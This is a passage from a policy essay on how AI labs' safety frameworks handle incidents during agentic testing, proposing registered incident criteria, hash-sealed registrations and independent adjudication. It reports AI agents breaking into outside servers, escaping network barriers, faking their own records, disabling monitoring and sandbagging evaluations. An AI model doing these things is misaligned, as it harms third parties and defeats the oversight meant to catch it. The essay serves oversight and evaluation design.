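Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of its rivals.

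OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. For hacking, the Critical level involves finding zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker). An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

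Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quotes, defines the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that level if its help to people with low to medium resources would add "expected harm at severe scale". Google's internal governance bodies decide on the response, so all three companies judge their own models.

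### What an incident triggers

These thresholds concern what a model can do. An agent that guesses a weak password and enters a real company's database has shown little hacking skill, so the event brings it no closer to OpenAI's Critical level, however badly the agent behaved. Responding to incidents during testing is not among the nine elements that METR found the policies tend to share.

Anthropic's policy has no clause on such incidents, but it requires a risk report every three to six months, with evidence about the models' capabilities and behavior. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. A break-in could lead someone to make that determination, but the policy doesn't oblige anyone to consider whether it should. The timing rules leave another gap, because a report covers the company's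 models as of a date up to 30 days before publication and need not fully cover anything later. The August 14, 2026 report covered models as of July 15, so Anthropic could have left out the three break-ins it identified on July 24 without breaching its policy.

OpenAI's framework was a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's comparison, the framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's April 2025 revision listed "Undermining Safeguards" among the areas for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. Agents that defeat a network barrier and fake their own records are undermining safeguards, but OpenAI had set no threshold for that category.

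The cybersecurity threshold could still apply. An expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had met the Critical standard, because they had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits. The standard's vague wording leaves room for dispute, according to the same article. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models had met the standard.

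On July 21, OpenAI promised to take the incident to its Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group under the framework, after completing its own review. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has sections on research security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but none on the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of the promised review. In a separate announcement about a newer model, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" and had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The rating of the internal research model, which was the source of most of the attack, remains unclear.

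A fixed route to the decision-makers would also have mattered because OpenAI's understanding of the event changed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. If every serious incident goes to the same people, the initial interpretation matters less. The route should name a role rather than a team, since teams can disappear. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

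A safety framework can cover a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice, which METR quotes, lets companies define risk tiers partly by propensities. Incidents in testing are some of the best evidence a lab will get about them.

### Declaring a threshold met without being sure

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help novices make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established this. Acting on doubt is sensible when waiting for proof could be disastrous, and OpenAI's rule for unsettled alerts follows the same principle.

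Despite the early decision, the protections did not work everywhere. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found some of the report's contents alarming, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

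Anthropic's second early declaration, in November 2026, concerned automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced it through three versions of the company's filing for its stock market listing:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
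- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

A day before the last filing, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, which is about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. As Zinner argues, expectations have to count because faster research shows up in benchmark trends only after it has happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

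The declaration's requirements are also unclear. Anthropic's policy lists plans for this stage, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. The more demanding measures are industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, Anthropic could argue that this requirement does not yet apply. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

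Incident criteria can avoid some of this trouble because they apply to events that have already happened. For example, a login to a stranger's server appears in a log, so nobody has to forecast it. The lab still has to specify in advance what it will do in response.

### METR's reviews and the factor of two

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, starting with a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2025). In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

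In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

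METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The dispute is therefore mainly about wording, but the wording left the public with more confidence than Anthropic had.

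The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate for October 2026 as a doubling, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. If the 1.97 figure was equally uncertain, with errors symmetric on a ratio scale, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 was just under a half. A threshold of exactly 2 can't settle such a case unless the lab has also decided how likely a crossing must be before it acts. Incident criteria need a similar rule wherever an incident's class depends on a rate or a grade.

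Outsiders cannot redo METR's analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, and METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report.

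### Changes made close to the line

Labs can also revise a threshold before it binds them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its revisions, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original promise to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. The table shows four changes that loosened a commitment or made a threshold harder to meet.

| Anthropic's change | What was happening | Anthropic's reason |
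|---|---|---|
| October 2024: doubled the interval between full assessments to six months | It had just finished an assessment three days late | Short intervals led to rushed, lower-quality testing |
| May 14, 2025: excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its ASL-3 security must stop | It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 eight days later | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger came from large numbers of users |
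| February 24, 2026: dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Two weeks earlier, it had reported that ruling out its AI research threshold was getting harder | If careful labs pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace |
| July 8, 2026: ruled that the research threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes | The next risk report would cover its models as of July 15 | The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

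The timing looks suspicious, but a lab trying only to improve its policy might also make changes at these moments, because people find a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. Anthropic also tightened some rules. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it began requiring itself to disclose every redaction. Anthropic still declared the research threshold met four months after changing it in July.

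The February change is the hardest to defend as a mere correction. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful labs went ahead, had "not yet arisen". It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk. Both conditions depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits it often won't know.

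OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework drew criticism for what it removed. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI answered that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical threshold extremely high, and said it was unclear how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

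Vague wording in a safety framework has already led to a dispute. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believes it complied, and says the disputed passage in the model's safety report only clarified ambiguous language in its framework. When a lab clarifies a rule in the same document that announces a model's release, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has explained the rule or changed it.

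In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its capability tests in advance, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious, and its best tests changed often. This is a good argument against fixing capability tests, which become useless once every model passes them, but a weaker one against fixing incident criteria, since an unauthorised login means much the same thing whichever model is responsible.

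### From incident class to consequence

A lab could use another table to connect its incident criteria to its safety framework. The deadlines below are suggestions. The 72-hour deadline matches the reporting deadline in New York and Illinois, so that the board hears about an incident no later than a state would.

| Class of event | What the lab must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | Use it in the next capability assessment | As scheduled |
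| Test artifact | Repair the fault, re-run the task and discard the old score | Before the result informs a release decision |
| Near miss | Strengthen the safeguard that nearly failed, re-run the task and tell the officer in charge of the framework | One week |
| Safety-relevant incident | Have that officer explain in writing whether it affects a threshold, and repeat the capability assessment if it might | Two weeks, and before release |
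| Serious incident, with a test fault as a certain or probable explanation of the model's conduct | Notify the board and hold every test that shares the fault | 72 hours |
| Any other serious incident | Notify the board, repeat the capability assessment, hold the model's release and any wider internal use, and give an outside reviewer the transcripts | 72 hours for the notice; the hold lasts until the reviewer reports |

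These duties are in addition to the immediate response that every serious incident requires whatever its cause, such as stopping runs and warning victims. The last row includes incidents whose cause nobody has graded yet. This gives a lab that wants to release its model a reason to investigate quickly. If the default were "probably the harness", the lab would benefit from leaving the cause undetermined.

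A mistyped address led one agent into a dentist's server. The lab tells the board about the break-in and checks every test that used the same address list, but the release can go ahead. Another agent switched off the monitoring program. No fault in the test explains this, so the lab delays the release.

The lab repeats the capability assessment because an incident can reveal abilities that the scored tests missed. A capture-the-flag score measures how often an agent reached the flag, so it would not record that OpenAI's agents also found an unknown flaw in the server meant to contain them. After such an event, the lab should compare what the agent did with the relevant threshold and either change its earlier rating or explain in writing why it still stands.

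Under this table, OpenAI's responders would have had to treat the message board they found on June 27 as a serious incident, because agents in separate runs were communicating. The board of directors would have been told by June 30, eleven days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. This is again hindsight, and the directors might have agreed with the on-call staff that the run could continue. But someone who wasn't responsible for finishing the test would have considered whether it should.

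A rule that only delayed releases would have had no effect in that case, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. The hold therefore also has to cover wider internal use. For a public model, the lab should instead decide within the same deadline whether to restrict access or add safeguards.

Heavier consequences also make it more tempting to classify an event as less serious. If calling an event a serious incident could delay a launch by a month, the person responsible for the launch date should not be the one who classifies it. The board could also receive a quarterly count of events in each class, including test artifacts. Forty artifacts and no incidents in a quarter would be a reason to re-read a sample of the transcripts.

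Outside reviewers could also examine the monitoring that should have caught the event. METR's *Updates* describes an October 2026 exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such a review takes longer than notifying the board, but a three-week delay is tolerable when a model has broken into someone else's systems and the lab cannot explain why.

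Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. It is not yet known whether the standards will cover incidents during testing. They could require each company to publish a table like the one above and name the person who applies it, but let the company choose deadlines that suit its tests.

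## Registering the criteria and recording changes

Giving someone else a dated copy of the incident criteria stops a lab from editing them unnoticed. But the lab can still reinterpret a vague rule, so the criteria have to be specific enough for an outsider to apply them to the logs.

### What to write down

For the example test with 2,000 runs over ten days, the lab could register the following:

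| Item | Entry | Later dispute it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact version of each, the agents' tools and time limits, and which safeguards are on | Whether the model in the incident is the one the lab released |
| Boundary | Every machine the agents may reach, and the results of a check that they can reach no others | Whether an agent broke out or used an open path |
| Event list | The eight triggers, with the rules for near misses and grouping | Whether an event counts as serious |
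| Expected behavior | The five listed behaviors and the update server's address | Whether the test was meant to produce the behavior |
| Stopping rules | Stop every run at the first outside contact, and at six blocked attempts in a day or 30 in total | Whether staff should have stopped earlier |
| Observation window | From the first trial run until 30 days after the last run | Whether an early or late event belongs to the test |
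| Adjudicators | Two named people, one from outside the lab, and a substitute for each | Whether the lab chose a lenient judge afterwards |
| Reporting date | 60 days after the last run, whatever the result | Whether the lab is holding back bad news |

The boundary probably takes the most work. "No internet access" only describes what the lab intends, and in Anthropic's exercises it was false. Before the first run, an engineer should try to reach outside addresses from an agent's machine, both directly and through the internal software server, and record each result. Repeating the check every morning would catch a setting that someone changes during testing. This check would probably have found Anthropic's open connection but missed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's software server. Even so, a list of reachable machines would have shown how much depended on that server.

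The lab should check its monitors too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls for a positive control, in which testers try their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability and measure how often the procedure reveals it. A lab can adapt this by running a harmless script that logs in to an unassigned machine, which should set off the second trigger. If it doesn't, a test with no recorded incidents would be little evidence that none occurred.

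If the lab switches to a newer model on day six, it should register the remaining runs as a separate test. Otherwise it could use five days without a serious incident under the old model to make the new one look safer.

### Heart attacks after the cut-off

A drug trial from 2000 shows why the observation window belongs in the registration. Merck had begun selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. Its VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) reports that patients on rofecoxib had about half as many stomach and upper-gut problems.

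The trial counted stomach events for about a month longer than heart events. The published article left out heart attacks in three patients on rofecoxib. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reports that including them raised the number of rofecoxib patients with heart attacks from 17 to 20, compared with four on naproxen, and increased the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00.

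A relative risk of 4.25 was already alarming, so the three cases made little difference overall. They mattered more among patients who had no medical need for aspirin, where they raised the count from nine against four to 12 against four. The article had concluded that the risk differed between these patients and those who did need aspirin. Curfman and colleagues, who edited the journal that published the trial, called that conclusion misleading. Even the corrected relative risk for patients who did not need aspirin was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 12.78.

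Nothing unusual seems to have happened in the omitted weeks. The tables imply about 0.73 heart attacks per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib before the cut-off and 0.78 after it. But when a trial has so few events, moving the cut-off by a few weeks can noticeably change the result, so nobody should be able to choose the date after seeing the data.

People still disagreed about how the date had been chosen. According to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, Merck said the heart attacks came after a "pre-specified cut-off date". Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, told Pharm Exec that an independent safety board had decided during the study to look at heart events and had set the date. Both accounts could be true if the board chose the date after the trial began but before the analysis. A dated registration with a time window for each kind of event would have shown when the cut-off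 was set.

Neither account explains why the article didn't mention the later cases separately. A memo from July 2000 indicates that at least two of the article's authors knew about these cases four and a half months before publication. A window should determine which events go into the main count, but the lab should still report events outside it.

As Berman points out, the article also compared the drugs in opposite directions, giving the stomach risk of rofecoxib relative to naproxen but the heart risk of naproxen relative to rofecoxib. Readers therefore saw a relative heart risk of 0.2, when the usual form would have given a figure close to five. A lab can prevent this by registering how it will express each rate, for example as serious incidents per 1,000 runs.

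The article's explanation for the heart attacks was that naproxen protected the heart. This resembles a lab's claim that the harness caused an incident, because both attribute a bad result to something other than the product being tested. VIGOR could not test the explanation because it had no placebo group. A later trial with a placebo group found an increased risk with rofecoxib, which Merck withdrew in September 2004.

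An agentic test should use the same window for every kind of event unless the lab registers a reason not to. The window should open with the first trial run, because agents can misbehave before the scored runs begin. The period set for the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, for example, left out the May sightings. The window should stay open after the last run, because agents can leave working accounts behind and victims may take weeks to notice a break-in. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, so a lab can't assume 30 days will be enough. If the lab discovers an event after the window closes, it should add the event to the report under the date it happened.

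### What existing protocols cover

Labs can borrow much of the procedure from *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), which divides an AI evaluation into six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the evaluator submits the plan to a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately. At the end of the conclusions phase, the evaluator publishes or files a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

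This protocol would need some changes before it could be used to register incident criteria. Carro and colleagues suggest removing details such as team members and exact timelines before registering. That makes sense for a performance benchmark, but an incident registration needs the names of the adjudicators and the dates of the window. The typical risks they ask evaluators to plan for are delays, loss of funding, poor data and unclear results, which are different in kind from an agent attacking a stranger's server. The protocol also has little practical record so far, since they demonstrated it on five existing studies and one hypothetical case.

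*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more useful for writing thresholds. It requires labs to state what could have changed their conclusion, and it gives a sample answer for an invented model. In the sample, the lab tells AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which results would raise the model to "Elevated Concern". At least three of five conditions must hold. One is that the model raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. An outsider could apply most of these conditions without asking the lab to explain them.

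Read literally, STREAM's scoring would give a lab full credit even if it answered "no" when asked whether it had registered its interpretation. The benchmarks STREAM covers also consist mostly of questions, so the model has little opportunity to break into anything.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a common format for published test results. Their framework lists preregistration among the design items, but the cards leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. Reuel and colleagues wanted to include only information that evaluators are likely to publish, because people tend not to fill in extra forms. Their data support this worry. Across the 635 benchmarks they applied the format to, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they were looking for. An incident registration with optional fields would probably be mostly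 empty as well.

The red-team paper proposes four reforms. Labs would register their harm categories, the rates they aim to detect, their sampling and their decision criteria, and they would publish results with proper error bounds. Independent bodies would keep some test material secret, and outsiders would check whether each test could support the claims based on it. The paper is mainly about how often a model produces harmful output, but its method for setting a threshold is also useful for incidents.

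The lab first decides how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If that ratio is L and the odds that the model is dangerous are $O_0$ before the test, a clean result must multiply those odds by no more than

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

Suppose a lab wants to know whether incidents occur in one run in 1,000, which it considers dangerous, or half as often, which it considers acceptable. It judges the two rates equally likely and a wrong release 100 times worse than a delay (L = 100), so τ is 0.01. After 2,000 clean runs, the odds that the rate is the dangerous one fall only from 1 to $(0.999/0.9995)^{2000}$, or 0.37. Reaching 0.01 would take 9,204 clean runs. The lab should register L before the test, because otherwise it could pick a value that 2,000 runs satisfy.

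The lab should also register what it will count as one run. The red-team paper explains that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial. The same reasoning applies to agents that share notes, because their results aren't independent either.

PREP-Eval's planning steps, STREAM's criteria, the item groups in Evaluation Cards and the four reforms do not list incidents or responses to them. AISI's 2024 preregistration mostly covered the results its tests were meant to measure, and OpenAI was still writing its incident triggers after the break-in. Neither is an example of a tester publishing incident criteria before a test.

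### Who should hold the copy

A public registry such as the Open Science Framework gives a plan a date that the lab can't alter. Researchers can keep a plan hidden there until they decide to release it. This protects sensitive details, but it also lets a lab hide an embarrassing plan for good. Carro and colleagues would also accept a version control system, which programmers use to track changes. That is weaker evidence if the lab runs the system itself, because outsiders have to trust the lab's dates.

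A government institute can read the whole document, including details that would help an attacker, and can object if a rule is too vague. Under STREAM, a lab similarly leaves dangerous information out of its public report, gives it to an independent party and prints a statement from that party. AISI could hold other testers' registrations, but it should register the criteria for its own tests elsewhere, perhaps with CAISI.

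An outside evaluator such as METR could hold the registered copy of the criteria. But evaluators depend on labs for access to models, so they may hesitate to announce that a lab has missed a reporting deadline. The lab should therefore agree in advance that whoever holds the copy may publish the registration date, the date of each amendment and any missed deadline without asking permission.

A reader who can ask for changes also makes it harder to register a test after running it. Carro and colleagues note that even a small required change can prevent this, because the finished test will no longer match the revised plan.

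### Sealing a document with a hash

If a lab doesn't want anyone to read its criteria before the test, it can publish a cryptographic hash of them. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The code for "hello world" begins b94d27b9, and the code for "Hello World" begins a591a6d4, so changing two letters to capitals produces a completely different code. The lab would use it as follows:

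1. It saves the final registration as a single file and adds a long random string, so that nobody can work out the contents by hashing likely guesses.
2. It runs the file through SHA-256.
3. Before the first run, it publishes the code somewhere it can't change the date, such as an institute's website.
4. On the reporting date, it publishes the file, including the random string.
5. Anyone can then run the file through SHA-256 and check that the code matches.

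To cheat by swapping files, the lab would need two different documents with the same code. Without a shortcut, finding such a pair would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

The lab can cheat much more easily by writing several registrations, publishing a code for each and later revealing only the most convenient one. If it is unsure about three rules, such as whether blocked attempts count as serious, eight documents would cover every combination of strict and lenient versions. The codes look random, so outsiders can't tell that the eight documents concern the same test.

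An institute could give each planned test a number, accept only one code for it, and disregard any code published elsewhere. The lab would also have to number every test it ran, because otherwise it could register the same test several times under different names. If the lab failed to open a sealed file by the reporting date, the institute would list the test as unreported.

A hash also can't show that the criteria are any good. The file could contain one meaningless sentence, and nobody would know until the test was over. The hash also doesn't prove that the test had not already begun. For these reasons, a lab should preferably give the full text to an institute or evaluator and publish the hash as well. The institute or evaluator can then object to weak criteria, and the published hash prevents them and the lab from quietly replacing the document together.

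### Changing the criteria

A lab will sometimes have good reasons to change its criteria. Carro and colleagues accept departures from a plan if the evaluator can clearly explain them, and STREAM allows a lab to change a registered interpretation if it acknowledges the change. Each amendment should state its date, the reason for it, who proposed it, and whether anyone involved had already seen results.

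In an agentic test, staff may start to see results within minutes because they read alerts while the runs continue. The lab could therefore label each amendment as made before the first run, made after the first run by people who had seen no results, or made after someone involved had seen results. Alerts count as results, as does a colleague's remark that something odd happened overnight. If the lab isn't sure who knew what, it should use the third label.

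Suppose that on day three of the example test, staff find that a harmless program has been contacting a second update server, which is not on the list of expected traffic. The lab adds the address to the list and records that it made the change after seeing results. From day four, this traffic no longer counts as an incident. The contacts from the first three days remain serious incidents under the original criteria, but the lab reports that the amended criteria would have excluded them, so readers can judge whether that exclusion is justified.

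A change that makes the criteria stricter needs less caution. If an agent opens an account with an outside service and no trigger covers this, the lab can add one at once and search earlier runs for similar events. It should report these events as a new category. The registration should also state that staff may always stop a test for reasons the criteria don't cover, so that nobody keeps a dangerous run going while waiting for an amendment.

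The original document has to stay available alongside every later version. Otherwise outsiders could see the reasons for each change but not how much the criteria had changed from the original.

### Leaks, lawsuits and delay

Publishing the criteria could help models evade them. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a later model might learn which acts testers look for. The red-team paper notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. A model that knew the test stops at six blocked attempts in a day might, in principle, stay below that number.

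The main event list is not very sensitive, however. Learning that it shouldn't log in to strangers' computers would do a model little harm and might even help. The lab should withhold the details that would help a model evade detection, such as the planted passwords, the exact thresholds and the location of the second set of logs. It can seal these with a hash and publish them once it stops using the test. A document the lab writes after training a model can't be in that model's training data, but an agent with internet access could still look it up during the test. For tests like AISI's, the lab should therefore seal the whole document until the last run ends.

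Sealing doesn't completely solve the problem, because a lab may want to reuse the same criteria for years. The lab can change the hidden details between tests, and the catch-all trigger gives some protection against a model that has learned to avoid only the listed acts.

A lab's lawyers may object that written criteria create evidence against the lab. If the lab registers a rule to stop at the first outside contact and then lets the test continue, the victim of a break-in can easily argue in court that the lab broke its own rule. The lawyers might also worry that opponents will quote the number of "serious incidents" without explaining that some were harmless.

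This objection is partly right, since a registration does make broken promises easier to prove. But not registering would not keep the other evidence out of court. The internal memo about the three heart attacks came out through a subpoena, and by then Merck faced about 9,200 lawsuits over Vioxx. A lab's alerts, chat messages and logs could come out the same way. A lab that followed its registered rules would at least have a dated record of doing so. It can also state in the registration that the label "serious incident" does not mean anyone was at fault.

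A more likely harm is that lawyers will make the criteria vague. A rule such as "Staff will consider appropriate action" is almost impossible to breach, but it doesn't tell the person on duty overnight what to do. An outside reader should reject a stopping rule like that.

The third objection is that registration slows testing down. STREAM describes labs producing their reports on "aggressive commercial schedules", and a week's delay before each test would be a real drawback. Carro and colleagues reply that registration mostly means doing work earlier that evaluators would have to do anyway. They also mention that AISI uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations. They concede that their protocol needs more documentation than the alternatives and doesn't suit very short timelines or routine tests with settled methods.

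Labs can avoid most of the delay by reusing one registration for the parts that rarely change. The same event list, expected behavior and stopping rules could cover every capture-the-flag test a lab runs in a year. For each new test, staff would add a page with the model and harness versions, the boundary check, the dates and the adjudicators. The first registration might take a week or two, but later ones should take a few hours, mostly for the boundary check.

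If a test is too urgent even for that, the lab can register the standing list with the model's name and the start time, then add the missing details within a day. It should still check the boundary before the first run, because an agent can get out within minutes and a test that urgent probably involves a model the lab knows little about.

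## Classifying events after the test

The people who apply the registered criteria after a test usually know how each event ended. Psychologists have found that knowing an outcome changes people's judgments, often without their noticing.

### Judging with the ending in mind

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students got only the passage. The others also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred, although this sentence was usually false. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

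Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students who did not know the result. Similarly, someone who knows that a test ended in a break-in may see an obvious warning in an alert that looked like ordinary scanning at the time.

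Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated it 9.2 points more likely, on average, than students who hadn't been told. When 94 more students guessed what uninformed students would say, the difference was 8.7 points. An investigator who decides what on-call staff should have realised faces much the same task.

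FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an index of replications, lists one successful replication of these experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. A separate experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found a gap of about 11 points. The bias is probably real, but its size in any particular setting is uncertain.

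People also judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy by five years, but kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70.

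The original experiment had only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people, following a registered plan, and found larger effects (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated decisions lower when the outcomes were bad.

The severity of an outcome also affects how experts judge the decisions that led to it. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anesthesiologists to review the cases. Making a temporary injury permanent cut the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making a permanent injury temporary raised it by 28.

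Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A lab with complete logs needs this indirect evidence less. In an agentic test, the outcome should affect the class only where the criteria mention it. Outcome bias is most likely to enter where readers must use judgment, such as when they grade the cause or apply the catch-all trigger. If the maintainer in AISI's case had accepted the malicious code, the harm would have been greater, but the agent's conduct up to that point would have been the same.

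### Adjudication committees

Large clinical trials often send possible heart attacks, strokes and other events to an adjudication committee, a group of doctors who decide whether each event meets the trial's definition. The doctors normally don't know which treatment the patient received. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) examined seven trials in which two experts reviewed each file independently. If they disagreed, the committee discussed the case, and its chair broke any tie. In the aspirin trial described in *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, staff redact the files before review. Under the protocol in *The effect of SENATOR*, which covers a trial of prescribing software, reviewers do not judge events from their own hospital.

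Extra readers help only if they make different mistakes. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, consider readers who each wrongly see an event in 10% of harmless cases. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong in

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%$$

of cases. If they always make the same errors, the rate stays at 10%. Discussion can make errors more alike, because one confident person may persuade the others. Readers should therefore record their own grades before they talk.

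A lab can use one rule to decide whether an incident is serious and another to decide its cause. If either of two readers can declare an incident serious, and each independently misses 10% of serious incidents, both will miss only 1%. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each reader independently objects to 10% of harmless events, at least one will object to 19% of them. That is tolerable when the fixed response is modest. A third reader, who could be one of the registered substitutes, should settle disagreements about the cause, where a milder grade can let a release go ahead.

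The test team should not choose which events the readers see. Kahan and colleagues show that filtering adds the team's misses to the readers' misses. If the team overlooks 20% of real incidents and the readers misjudge 5% of those they receive, the lab misses 24% in total (20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%). It is safer for the team to forward every event that meets a trigger, along with any other event it can't definitely rule out.

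To calculate kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, suppose two readers classify 100 events as follows:

| | Reader B: incident | Reader B: artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: incident | 20 | 10 |
| Reader A: artifact | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 events. But each calls 30% of events incidents, so two people guessing at those rates would agree $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%$ of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining 42 points that they achieve:

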